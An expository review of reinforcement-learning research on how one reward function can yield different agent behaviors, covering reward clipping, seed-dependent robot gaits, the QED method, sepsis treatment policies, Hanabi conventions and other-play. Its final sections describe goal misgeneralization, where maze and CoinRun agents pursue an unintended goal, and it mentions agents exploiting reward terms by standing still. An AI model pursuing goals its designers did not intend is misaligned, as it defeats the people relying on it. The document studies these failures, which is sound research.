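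Reward clipping can reverse the ranking of two agents. For Atari games, standard PPO code replaces every reward with +1, 0 or −1 according to its sign. Suppose one agent collects ten rewards of 10 points each and another collects a single reward of 1,600, which is what eating one ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can earn (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016). The second agent scores 1,500 points more, but after clipping the first has a total reward of 10 and the second has 1. The 2016 paper, *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, reports that clipping sometimes leads to qualitatively different behavior. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes clipping as training agents to collect rewards often instead of collecting a large total, which works well in some tasks and badly in others.

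Code can also change the learning signal without changing any individual reward. In games with several lives, the standard Atari code treats each lost life as the end of an episode, so rewards earned with the next life do not count toward earlier actions. Time limits can have a similar effect. A robot that falls can earn nothing more, but one stopped by a time limit could have kept going, so the learner should include an estimate of what it would have earned. According to an ICLR Blog Track post, the official PPO code leaves this estimate out. Every HalfCheetah episode ends at the time limit, so that code trains its agents as if they could earn nothing after step 1,000.

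Changing the weight initialization or learning-rate annealing does not change the rewards that a given sequence of actions earns, so any resulting differences cannot come from different rewards. When only the scores differ, as in Engstrom and colleagues' ablation, failed optimization could explain the difference, as it could for differences between seeds.

None of the three code comparisons tested whether agents with similar scores act differently. Henderson and colleagues compared the codebases by return, Hundal and colleagues compared average game scores, and Engstrom and colleagues added only measures of how far each update moved the policy. The three better Atari libraries would suit such a test because their scores did not differ significantly on 47 games, though with five runs each this does not prove the scores were equal. Code could plausibly affect strategy too, since Hussing and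 colleagues made separately trained policies more alike by changing only how the algorithm sets their randomness.

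## Equal scores from different gaits and different treatments

Showing that a reward does not determine agents' strategy requires measuring both how much they score and how they act. Early reports of strange movement in simulated robots usually included only measurements of how the agents acted.

### Odd gaits in older experiments

Humanoid is a simulated human body that earns reward for moving forward and staying up. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* reports training it with random search from 100 seeds. Some of the resulting robots hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl. The policies used no neural network and computed each torque as a weighted sum of the observations. Every run started with all weights at zero, so the seed affected only the search directions and the simulator's random events. Different gaits evidently do not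 require millions of weights or different starting networks.

The gaits are weak evidence that different ways of moving can earn equal scores. They appeared on the seeds that trained slowly, so a gait such as hopping on one leg may have been a worse solution. Half of all runs reached a return of 6,000 within 21 minutes on one machine, while a quarter needed more than 45 minutes.

Humanoid's reward function shows how easily different behaviors can earn similar returns. An agent gets 5 points for every step without a fall, so a robot that stands still for 1,000 steps scores almost 5,000, and one that also falls forward at the end scores more than 5,000. At least one earlier paper had counted 2,500 as success, a score that a motionless robot easily exceeds. The random-search researchers raised the threshold to 6,000. They also removed the per-step bonus during training, because it had led their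 method to produce robots that just stood still.

Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, describes a HalfCheetah agent that learned to move forward while lying on its back. He guesses that the agent first discovered through random exploration that falling forward earned more than standing still. Once it fell forward every time, it found that a burst of force would flip it onto its back and earn slightly more reward. From there, learning to push itself along upside down was probably easier than learning to get up and run. Each of these steps raises the return, so the reward would have reinforced them all. Irpan calls the result a poor local optimum but doesn't report its return. A robot that moved fast enough on its back would earn as much as an upright one, but nobody showed that this one did.

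### What an average score hides

Researchers usually say two agents score the same when their averages match, but an average can reveal little about individual games. Clary and colleagues trained agents on five Atari games with three algorithms and had each agent play a hundred games. On Q\*bert, a game about hopping around a pyramid of cubes, agents trained with the A2C algorithm averaged 2,425 points, which was among the scores they got least often. Their games fell into two groups, one well below the average and one well above it. Agents trained on Q\*bert with the other two algorithms, PPO and ACKTR, had no such groups, so Clary and colleagues infer that the game itself was probably not the cause.

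The reported standard error for this average is only 53.8, but if it comes from all 1,000 games, the standard deviation of single-game scores is about 53.8 × √1,000 ≈ 1,700 points. On Breakout, the average was 209.3 with a standard error of 3.2, yet scores covered nearly the entire range possible on the first level.

Suppose one agent always scores 2,400, while another scores 700 in half its games and 4,100 in the rest. Both have the same expected return, which is what the algorithm is designed to maximize, so they rank equally under the reward function. The difference would still matter to anyone who had to rely on one of them.

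Clary and colleagues recorded only scores, so the two groups on Q\*bert are indirect evidence of different ways of playing.

### Measuring how differently two runs behave

Hussing and colleagues measured both score and behavior on 18 robot-control tasks. For each task, they trained ten agents from different seeds for two million steps with each of two versions of SAC. SAC-LN normalizes the signals inside the network, which keeps value estimates from growing without limit. MAD-SAC also does this, and trains its value estimates partly on data from a learned model of the environment. Both versions achieved high returns, but the policies from different runs diverged greatly.

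Separately trained agents moved differently on a task in which a cheetah robot learns to run. Hussing and colleagues put three MAD-SAC agents in the same starting position and recorded 25 steps of each. One started with a small hop, another walked, and the third made a medium-sized hop and then a larger jump. They report that agents generally did well on this task but do not give separate returns for these three. The recordings cover only the start of a run, so the three cheetahs may have moved more alike at full speed.

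Written out, the consistency measure that Hussing and colleagues use to put a number on such differences is

V = E over pairs of runs (i, j) [ E over states s [ D(πᵢ(·|s), πⱼ(·|s)) ] ]

where E means an average and πᵢ(·|s) is the set of probabilities that run i's policy gives to each action in state s. D is a measure of how far apart two such sets are. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

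D(p‖q) = Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a))

which is zero if p and q are identical. It can depend on which policy comes first, so they average the two directions. A lower V means that runs behave more alike.

Consider two runs that choose between hopping and stepping. In state A, the first run hops with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1, so the divergence is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9) ≈ 1.76. In state B, both hop with probability 0.5, so the divergence is 0. If the runs spend a quarter of their time in A and the rest in B, then V = 0.25 × 1.76 + 0.75 × 0 ≈ 0.44.

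V gives no weight to states that no agent reaches, so it measures differences in what agents do on the task itself and does not measure off-distribution behavior. Hussing and colleagues evaluate each algorithm on the states that its own ten agents visit. They reason that different gaits lead to different states and that this is part of the behavior. They also warn against interpreting V without the return, since an algorithm that always outputs the same useless policy has a perfect V of 0.

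Torques are continuous, so the agents in these experiments choose each one from a bell curve with some average and some width. When two bell curves have the same width σ, the divergence is

D = (gap between the averages)² / 2σ²

A gap of 0.2 between the actions two agents favor, with a width of 0.1, gives a divergence of 2. If the width grows to 1 and the gap stays the same, the divergence drops to 0.02. An algorithm can therefore cut the divergence a hundredfold just by making its agents act more randomly, so a lower divergence is not enough to show that runs have come to agree.

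### Why a higher temperature pulls runs together

SAC and its relatives add a bonus for randomness to what the agent maximizes. At each step the agent gets r + αH, where r is the reward and H is the entropy of the policy, a measure of randomness that is highest when all actions are equally likely. The number α is the temperature. With finitely many actions, the best policy under this objective is a Boltzmann policy, which chooses action a with a probability proportional to

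exp(Q(s, a)/α)

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking a in state s. At a low temperature, the policy nearly always takes the action with the highest value. At a high temperature, it spreads its choices more evenly.

In the three-by-three grid, several paths have the same return, and moving right and moving down from the start are both worth −4. Suppose training leaves a small error in each run, so that the first run estimates −3.9 for right and −4.1 for down, and the second estimates −4.1 for right and −3.9 for down. The table shows how often each run would move right if these were the only two actions.

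| Temperature | Run 1 moves right | Run 2 moves right | KL divergence | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 99.995% | 0.005% | 10.0 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 73% | 27% | 0.46 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 62% | 38% | 0.12 | 1 |

The value estimates are the same in every row. An error of 0.1 sends the two agents in different directions almost every time at the lowest temperature, but makes only a modest difference at the highest.

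The last column comes from a theorem that Hussing and colleagues prove. Pick a number κ and let Δ be the largest disagreement between the two runs' value estimates in a state, which is 0.2 here. If the temperature in that state is at least Δ/κ, then

KL ≤ 2κ

The proof splits the divergence into two parts, one from the difference between the value estimates for the chosen action and the other from the difference between the sums that turn the exponentials into probabilities. Each part is at most Δ/α, so the divergence is at most 2Δ/α, which the condition on the temperature limits to 2κ. The theorem requires a finite set of actions, Boltzmann policies, and the same temperature in both runs.

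A second theorem covers the cost. If both runs keep using this shared temperature and it falls as their estimates converge, the estimates approach the true optimal values except for an error of at most

γ × α_min × ln(number of actions) / (1 − γ)

where α_min is the lowest temperature allowed. With γ = 0.99, four actions and a floor of 0.01, the remaining error is at most about 1.4.

The entropy bonus thus selects one policy when the reward function leaves actions tied. According to *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the technique came from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward function from observed behavior, and where researchers needed a way to choose among several optimal policies. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that adding the bonus makes the optimal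 policy unique. On the grid, that policy moves right or down from the start with equal probability.

### How QED sets the temperature

Applying the theorem requires knowing how much two runs disagree, but a run in progress has no access to any other. Using one high temperature everywhere would avoid this problem but damage learning. Hussing and colleagues show this damage with a toy task that has a single state and two equally good actions, −2 and 2. They gave the agent data only on actions between −3 and 0. At a temperature of 0.1, it learned to choose actions near −2, the one good action in its data. At 0.15, it tried a much wider range of actions, including many that it had no data on and whose value it overestimated. It then drifted toward those actions and away from the real rewards.

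Their method, Q-value Expectile Disagreement (QED), raises the temperature only in states where the value estimates seem unreliable. SAC already trains two networks, called critics, to estimate the value of actions. For each state in an update, QED uses the disagreement between the critics as a stand-in for disagreement between runs.

1. Draw eight actions from the current policy.
2. Have both critics estimate the value of each action, and take the absolute difference between the two estimates.
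3. Combine the eight differences into an expectile at level 0.9, a kind of average in which differences above it weigh nine times as much as differences below it.
4. Divide the result by k × d, where d is the number of action dimensions and k is a setting that controls how strongly disagreement raises the temperature.
5. If the result is below the temperature that SAC would normally use, take SAC's temperature instead. If it is above 0.2, use 0.2.
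6. Update the policy with this temperature.

For a robot with six torques, k = 0.2 and an expectile of 0.12, the temperature is 0.12/(0.2 × 6) = 0.1. If the critics' disagreement later falls to a tenth of that level, the formula gives 0.01. Once this value drops below SAC's usual temperature, the agent trains as it would have without QED. Drawing the eight actions from the policy avoids searching all actions for the largest disagreement, which would tend to select actions the critics were never trained on.

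The stand-in has some support. Across the 18 tasks, early disagreement between two critics within a run predicted disagreement between critics from different runs, with an R² of 0.77. But this task-level correlation does not show that two critics in one run disagree in the same states where separate runs do, which the method relies on. None of the theorem's three conditions holds exactly in these experiments either, because the actions are continuous, the policies are Gaussian, and each run sets its own temperature, so the case for QED rests on its experimental results.

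### What happened to behavior and return

QED cut the divergence between runs by about two orders of magnitude with both versions of SAC, and returns did not fall when k was well chosen. Reducing the divergence to its lowest level, close to 1, lowered the return by about 5% with MAD-SAC and by more than 10% with SAC-LN. A fixed high temperature also brought runs closer together, but at the lowest divergence it scored about 7% below QED on average, mainly because more runs failed.

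Because a wider bell curve alone can lower the divergence, Hussing and colleagues also compared the agents' actions. They ran each MAD-SAC agent for 20 episodes of 100 steps, which reduces the risk of mistaking one unusual episode for a difference between agents. They then added up the distances between different agents' actions. These distances also fell sharply, and fell further as k got smaller. More random choices would not bring actions closer together, so the agents must have come to favor more similar actions. In the videos, all the QED cheetahs also began with a wide jump.

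Hussing and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The critics' disagreement can take a long time to disappear, and it is unclear when it should be expected to end. Training needs more experience because agents keep exploring until the critics agree. Consistency reduces performance more on tasks with more joints to control, and the divergence on those tasks often stays above 1, which the researchers consider an important threshold for similar behavior over many steps. If two runs' distributions over a single torque have equal widths, a divergence of 1 still means that their preferred actions are about 1.4 widths apart.

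For each task, all these runs used the same reward function. QED changed only the algorithm, A in π = F(R, E, A, C, s), and the runs agreed far more. The reward was compatible with a hop, a walk or a jump as the way to start running, and the agents settled on one only when the algorithm's temperature rule was changed.

The entropy bonus is part of what the agent maximizes, so QED did change the objective. The result still supports the conclusion that reward underdetermines behavior, because the designer's reward function does not include the temperature, and a prediction of the cheetah's first move from that function would have left out what decided it. Ordinary SAC also has an entropy bonus, which in theory already gives it a single best policy. Its runs still diverged, presumably because the errors in their value estimates were large compared with the temperature, as in the first row of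 the grid example.

A harder objection is that QED may have worked partly by improving optimization. It makes agents explore more, and on a difficult task where a one-legged robot learns to hop, it raised scores as well as making runs more alike. Perhaps the wide jump is the best way to start, and the agents that hopped or walked had not found it yet. In that case the reward did rank the behaviors, and the ordinary algorithm failed to find the best one. The similar average returns across the 18 tasks make a large difference in quality unlikely, but they cannot exclude a small one. The cheetahs' different starts are probably best described as near-ties, where one behavior may well earn more reward, but not enough more for training to find it reliably.

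### Sepsis treatments learned from hospital records

It matters little whether a simulated cheetah starts with a hop or a jump, but in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) found a similar ambiguity in drug treatment. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but disagree about how best to combine them. Several research groups had tried to use deep reinforcement learning to learn a treatment policy from hospital records.

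Lu and colleagues used the records of 7,956 intensive-care patients, divided into periods of about an hour. At each point the policy chooses one of five dose levels for fluids and one of five for vasopressors, which makes 25 possible actions. The reward comes from a separate network that predicts the patient's risk of dying within 30 days:

r = ln(f/(1 − f)) − ln(f′/(1 − f′))

Here f is the predicted risk before the treatment period and f′ the risk after it. If the risk falls from 20% to 10%, the reward is ln(0.25) − ln(0.111) ≈ 0.81.

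They trained a version of deep Q-learning on these records several times, changing only the seed. The agents never treated anyone, so every run learned from the same patients, doctors' decisions and rewards.

The trained policies still differed. Lu and colleagues counted how often each policy recommended each of the 25 actions for patients they had held out of training. Recommended fluid amounts were similar across seeds, but vasopressor use varied considerably. The policies' estimated values were close. Lu and colleagues conclude that many solutions have similar estimated quality but different treatments, not that training sometimes got stuck at a bad solution. The problem, in their words, "is not sufficiently constrained".

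With rewards based on how long patients survived and how sick they were at the end of their stay, the recommendations varied much more between seeds than with the hourly reward, although the estimated values were again similar. These rewards are closer to what a doctor wants to achieve, but a reward that arrives long after a decision gives the learner less information about which of the many earlier doses helped.

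The claim that the policies were equally good is much weaker here than in a simulator, where researchers can run a policy and count its rewards. Nobody could ethically try five experimental treatment policies on patients, so Lu and colleagues estimated each policy's value from the old records. Such estimates rely on patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy recommends. If a policy recommends a high vasopressor dose for a certain kind of patient, and doctors gave that dose to one such patient in 50, the estimate depends heavily on what happened to those few people. They used a weighted doubly robust estimator, which fills some of the gaps with a model's predictions, but the model can be wrong too.

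Lu and colleagues acknowledge that such estimators can have high variance and bias, which is why they mostly compared policies by their recommended actions. But their argument that many solutions are equally good still depends on the estimator. They could not use it for the long-term rewards, so they used the networks' own value estimates instead. Similar estimates there show only that the networks predicted similar success for their own policies.

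The estimates also appear to miss harmful recommendations. For the less severely ill patients, the agents were five to seven times as likely as doctors to recommend vasopressors. For the sickest patients, the agents rarely recommended the maximum doses that doctors commonly gave. Lu and colleagues regard these recommendations as clearly harmful and suspect that the agents were extrapolating to treatments that rarely appear in the records. Two policies with this flaw can have the same estimated value but be wrong to different degrees.

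The variation in vasopressor use may therefore have little to do with ties in the reward function. If someone could observe what each policy did to real patients, the policies might earn clearly different rewards. The records do not contain those outcomes, so the learner had to estimate them, and the seed affected its estimates. This resembles the case of the red ball that appears on the grid only after training.

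In either case, if a hospital adopted one of these policies, luck would partly determine how often the policy recommended vasopressors. In most of their other experiments, Lu and colleagues trained five policies and kept the one with the highest estimated value, as researchers commonly do. When the estimates are this close and this noisy, which policy is kept depends partly on luck.

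## Hanabi agents that fail with partners from another run

In a cooperative game such as Hanabi, researchers can put agents from separate training runs on the same team, where a mismatch between their strategies lowers the score. This test isn't possible with the simulated cheetahs, because each one runs alone.

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players. The deck has five colors with cards numbered 1 to 5, and the team tries to build one stack per color in ascending order. Players hold their cards facing outward, so they see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or spends a hint token to point out all of a teammate's cards of one color or one number. Three misplayed cards end the game. The players share one score, the number of cards they have stacked, up to 25.

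Because hints are scarce, good players use them to convey more than their literal content. Pointing out a blue card might also mean "play it now", but only to a partner who knows the code. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, call such a code a convention, a term they take from the philosopher David Lewis. To measure conventions, they calculate how often plays should fail if players knew only what the rules reveal, then subtract the actual failure rate. Across five agents that infer progressively more from a partner's moves, the difference rises from 1.6 to 21.7 percentage points.

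### Self-play and cross-play

Hanabi agents usually learn by self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself. Cross-play pairs agents from separate runs. If π and ρ are the policies from two runs of a two-player game, their cross-play score is

XP(π, ρ) = ½ [J(π¹, ρ²) + J(ρ¹, π²)]

where J(π¹, ρ²) is the average return when π takes the first seat and ρ the second. Pairing a policy with itself gives its self-play score.

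Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained 12 agents with SAD, then the best-performing reinforcement learning method for Hanabi, in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. The agents averaged 23.97 points when playing with copies of themselves and 2.52 when playing with one another. In one pair, an agent hinted the fifth color to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

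The 12 agents differed in network design as well as seed, because Hu and colleagues used four designs with three seeds each. They also report a much smaller drop for one self-play agent, which scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in seed, but they had picked that agent for its good cross-play. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, training a version of PPO with one network design and changing only the seed. In two-player games the average score fell from 24.51 in self-play to 15.45 in cross-play, and in four-player games it fell from 24.59 to 0.31.

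### Why the reward cannot choose between conventions

Suppose a pair of agents uses a blue hint to mean "play your newest card" and a red hint to mean "discard your oldest". Now swap the two colors everywhere in their policies. For any order of the deck, there is a twin deck with red and blue exchanged, on which the new pair plays the same game move for move and gets the same score. Shuffling makes both decks equally likely, so the two conventions have exactly the same expected return. If φ stands for the swap,

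J(φ(π)) = J(π)

The same holds for all 5! = 120 ways of rearranging the colors. A convention that gives every color its own meaning therefore has 120 versions with equal return. Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) note in *Expected Return Symmetries* that learning has no basis for selecting a policy over its relabeled version unless something else, such as the initial weights, favors one. If the random initial weights favor no color on average, training is equally likely to end in any of the 120 versions. Two runs that learned this convention would then agree on all five colors with probability 1/120.

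This is the clearest case of underdetermination, because the objections to the earlier cases do not apply. The agents optimized the reward well, scoring about 24 out of 25 with the partners they trained with. Gaits with apparently equal returns could have differed slightly in quality without anyone noticing, but here the tie is exact and follows from the rules of the game, so longer training or a better optimizer would not break it.

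Once an agent's partner is fixed, the reward favors one convention. If the partner plays its newest card whenever it gets a blue hint, the agent loses points by using blue hints for anything else. But the reward doesn't determine which convention the pair adopts together. In cross-play, each agent plays with a partner it never trained with, so the pair can score poorly even if both agents optimized their training reward perfectly.

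An exact tie in reward does not force runs to differ. A policy that treats all colors alike stays the same when colors are swapped, so if all the best policies were like this, color symmetry could not lead runs to different ones. The clash that Hu and colleagues describe may also involve more than color. Swapping colors cannot turn "discard" into "play", although the partner may have used another color to mean "discard".

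### The lever game

Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating. If both pull the same lever, they score 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. They score nothing if they pull different levers.

Self-play agents learn to pull one of the nine levers that pay 1 instead of the single lever that pays 0.9. The nine are interchangeable, so which one an agent learns to pull depends on the seed. Two separately trained agents match with probability 1/9 and earn 0.11 on average. They would have earned 0.9 if both had pulled the lower-paying lever, since there is only one. Across 30 seeds, self-play agents earned 1 point in training and failed almost completely with new partners.

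Other-play, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, trains an agent to do well with a partner that has relabeled the game at random. Its objective is

J_OP(π) = average over φ of J(π¹, φ(π²))

where φ ranges over every relabeling that leaves the game unchanged. In the lever game, these are the rearrangements of the nine equal levers. Suppose a policy pulls the 0.9 lever with probability p and divides the rest among the other nine in any way. The relabeling spreads the partner's remaining choices evenly over those nine, so the objective becomes

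J_OP = 0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9

The expected reward under other-play is 0.11 if the agents never pull the 0.9 lever, 0.25 if each pulls it half the time, and 0.9 if they always pull it. Other-play therefore learns to pull the 0.9 lever, the only one that successful self-play never chooses.

### Other-play in Hanabi

To apply this to Hanabi, Hu and colleagues shuffled the color names separately for each player at the start of every training game. One player might see a card as blue while the other saw it as green, so a code that depended on particular colors no longer worked. They also tested an auxiliary task in which the network predicts whether each card is playable or safe to discard. The table gives average scores for 12 agents per method.

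| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-play raised the cross-play score of plain SAD by almost 13 points and barely lowered its self-play score. The agents could evidently score just as well without relying on particular colors, and the game's scoring had given them no reason to avoid that reliance. The auxiliary task raised the cross-play score even more, without using the color symmetry. Hu and colleagues attribute this to agents relying more on what hints literally reveal.

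The benefit seems to extend to human partners. Twenty members of a board game club, none of them expert players, each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The two agents also came from different training setups, so other-play may not explain the whole difference.

The choice of code strongly affected PPO's scores on robot and Atari tasks, but it seems to matter less here. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, trained other-play agents with 22 versions of PPO on Yokai, a newer cooperative benchmark, and kept the 11 versions that did well enough in self-play. Agents from the same version but different seeds averaged 4.89 points together, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85. Among versions that had learned the game, changing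 the code added no measurable mismatch beyond what the seed caused.

### Conventions that other-play leaves open

Shuffling the colors removes only conventions that depend on specific colors. One of Hu and colleagues' other-play agents used a hint of any color to mean "play your fifth card". Rearranging the colors doesn't change this convention, so other-play does not penalize it, but it fails with a partner who reads color hints differently.

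Muglich and colleagues tried to cover such cases with a broader kind of relabeling called an expected return symmetry. It turns each of the best policies into another equally good one, even if applying it to the game itself would change the rules. They found approximate symmetries by training several policies and searching for relabelings that preserved the score. In Hanabi, plain PPO agents averaged 4.02 in cross-play. Other-play with all 120 color symmetries raised this to 8.61, while other-play with just 11 learned symmetries raised it to 21.64. Self-play scores stayed near 24 with all three methods, so many of the clashes must have come from conventions that swapping colors could not reconcile.

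The method did worse on Overcooked V2, a game in which agents prepare meals together. Cross-play scores rose from 6.74 to 15.8, but self-play scores fell from 162 to 28, so the gap between them narrowed mainly because agents played worse with their own training partners.

Other-play can also have several best solutions that clash with one another. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, show this with a game of two levers and two rounds. Each round pays 1 if the players match and −1 if they don't, and after the first round each player sees what the other did. The players can only guess in the first round, which is worth 0 on average. If they happen to match, they can both repeat their choice or both switch to the other lever, and either plan guarantees a match in round two. If they fail to match, they guess again. Both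 plans have an expected return of

0 + ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5

If one player repeats and the other switches, every match in round one leads to a mismatch in round two, and the expected return is −0.5. Other-play ranks the two plans equally, and in experiments different runs learned different plans. Hu and colleagues argued that other-play was the best method two designers could agree on, but their proof assumed a single best solution. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that such ties, rather than poor optimization, may explain the gap of more than 8 points that remained between self-play and cross-play for SAD with other-play.

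To fix the mismatch, they trained up to 32 policies per designer, scored each with a randomly initialized network that all designers share, and kept the policy with the highest score. This nearly eliminated the mismatch in their small games. They still considered the fix unsatisfactory because the designers have to agree on an arbitrary number in advance, and the method was supposed to make such agreement unnecessary.

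### More randomness in training

A simpler change works better in Hanabi. Forkel and colleagues raised the weight of PPO's entropy bonus, the counterpart of SAC's temperature, and had the trained agents always take their most probable action. In the table, the low weight is 0.01 and the high weight is 0.05, or 0.08 with five players.

| Players | Self-play, low weight | Cross-play, low weight | Self-play, high weight | Cross-play, high weight |
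|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With two players, the gap between self-play and cross-play almost disappeared, although the scoring was unchanged. Forkel and colleagues also prove that above some weight, training reaches the same policy from any starting point, and that this policy respects every symmetry of the game. The proof covers policies stored as tables and updated continuously with exact gradients, not neural networks. The researchers withdrew an earlier claim about noisy, step-by-step updates after finding a mistake in its proof.

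The method can also remove useful behavior. In another of their examples, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob tries to guess which. Alice can turn a light on or off without penalty, show Bob the animal for a penalty, or quit for 1 point. Bob can guess, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or quit for 1 point. Each of the two possible light codes earns 10 points if Alice and Bob both use it, but they lose 10 if they use opposite codes. If the penalty is 3, showing the animal earns 7 with any sensible partner, and agents trained with enough randomness learn to do it. If the penalty is 8, showing the animal still earns 2, but by the time the randomness is high enough to remove the light codes, Bob's guesses are too unreliable and Alice learns to quit. In Yokai, the gap closed only at weights so high that the agents hardly learned anything.

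Language models face the same problem when they play a version of this game from written instructions. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which Gemini 3 Pro turned the light on for a cat and GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog. Each had reasoned that its own reading was the usual or natural one. Showing the animal would have earned a safe 5 points. Different companies trained these models, and neither learned the game by reinforcement, so the misunderstanding is not evidence about runs that share a reward.

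### How far cross-play failures generalize

Low cross-play scores can have causes other than clashing conventions. *OvercookedV2* (2025) reports that separately trained agents in some kitchens fail because a new partner leads them into states they never saw in training. Training agents from a wider range of states nearly closed the gap between self-play and cross-play in one kitchen and eliminated complete failures in two others. Some of the points lost in Hanabi may have a similar cause, since one misread hint can lead to positions that neither agent has seen.

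Separate runs can also be compatible without any special method. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) found that simulated driving agents from five seeds did about as well with one another as with copies of themselves. By contrast, Treutlein and colleagues give the example of robots that avoid collisions by swerving left or right and would crash half the time with robots from another run. Roads may contain enough cues, such as lanes, to settle most of these choices.

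### Different conventions, same goal

The Hanabi results show that a reward can underdetermine an agent's dispositions. After the same hint, one agent reliably discards while another plays a card, and the reward did not select either habit. But the results do not show that the agents have different goals. Each convention is a means to the same shared score, just as British and French drivers keep to opposite sides of the road but all want to avoid a crash. No agent would gain if everyone used its convention rather than an equivalent one.

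Fukushima and Puphal's experiments fit this reading. They prevented trained agents from playing cards in a situation where a convention usually guided them. The score fell little more than when they blocked equally frequent plays at random, partly because the agents made the blocked plays in other situations instead. Blocking plays in several such situations at once lowered the score by 1.84 points, while the drops from blocking them separately added up to 0.77. So the agents could often replace one convention with another, as you would expect if the conventions were means to an end. But a network that had learned many overlapping habits might do the same, so the experiment does not establish that the agents value the score. A test for different values has to let agents choose between outcomes, such as two objects in a maze, rather than between two ways of reaching the same outcome.

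## Maze agents whose preferred object depends on the seed

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train an agent to navigate randomly generated mazes to a yellow diagonal line, the only thing that earned a reward. They then placed the agent in mazes that contained a red line and a yellow gem but no yellow line, so it could go to the shape or the color it was trained on, but not both. It sometimes got stuck in a corner, but otherwise it usually went to the gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding mazes where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem.

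Langosco and colleagues report that this behavior was consistent across several seeds, without saying how many. If the designer had wanted the agent to look for lines, all these runs would have gone wrong in the same way. The training rewards were equally compatible with seeking yellow things and seeking lines, so something else the runs shared, such as the network design or the image format, must have led the agents to follow color. Comparing seeds can therefore reveal that a reward underdetermines behavior, but it can't rule this out when the seeds agree.

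### Goal misgeneralization

Goal misgeneralization happens when an agent still acts competently off-distribution but earns little reward because it appears to pursue a goal the designer didn't intend. Getting lost in the new environment is a different failure, because the agent no longer acts competently.

Langosco and colleagues also demonstrated goal misgeneralization in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged obstacles and ran to the end, often skipping the coin. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. The reward function stayed the same, so in the notation π = F(R, E, A, C, s), changing E was enough to alter what the agent pursued.

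The choice of training objective can also matter. Training usually maximizes the average return over levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies the alternative of minimizing worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the agent's return and the best return possible. It proves that goal misgeneralization can occur when training approximately maximizes average return, but not when it approximately minimizes worst-case regret. In grid-world experiments, regret-based methods were more robust, although they didn't always find policies that minimize worst-case regret. Such methods presumably still need some levels in which the intended and unintended goals require different behavior, and the yellow-line mazes contained none.

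Langosco and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralization requires training varied enough to teach robust skills, and another goal that matches the intended one in training but diverges from it later. These conditions leave open which goal the agent learns. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) attributes that to random effects, such as the initial weights, and to inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and its training algorithm to learn some patterns more readily than others. The seed could determine the goal if these biases are weak, but if they strongly favor one goal, different seeds should lead to the same one, as they seemed to in the maze.

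### A smaller maze and a hundred agents

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 maze agents to find out where the preference for color came from. They began with the original code, which shrinks each picture of the maze from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 mazes, they found that this made the line disappear about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time.

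An agent with no preference would therefore appear to prefer the gem. Suppose it goes to whichever object it can see, and picks one at random if it can see both or neither. It would choose the gem with probability

½ + ½ × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.65

where 0.8 and 0.5 are the chances that the gem and the line are visible. The original agent's 89% is well above this, so it probably did prefer the gem, but the result is weaker than it first appeared.

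Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler version to remove such differences between the objects. Every maze was 5 × 5 squares and had no dead ends, so the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. They redrew the lines and gems in pure colors that stayed visible in the small picture. These changes also cut a training run from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to 40 minutes, which made large numbers of runs practical.

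The researchers trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the seed, and gave each one ten million steps so that all of them would finish learning. They then tested every agent on the same 1,000 mazes, none of which had appeared in training. In these mazes, touching either object ended the episode.

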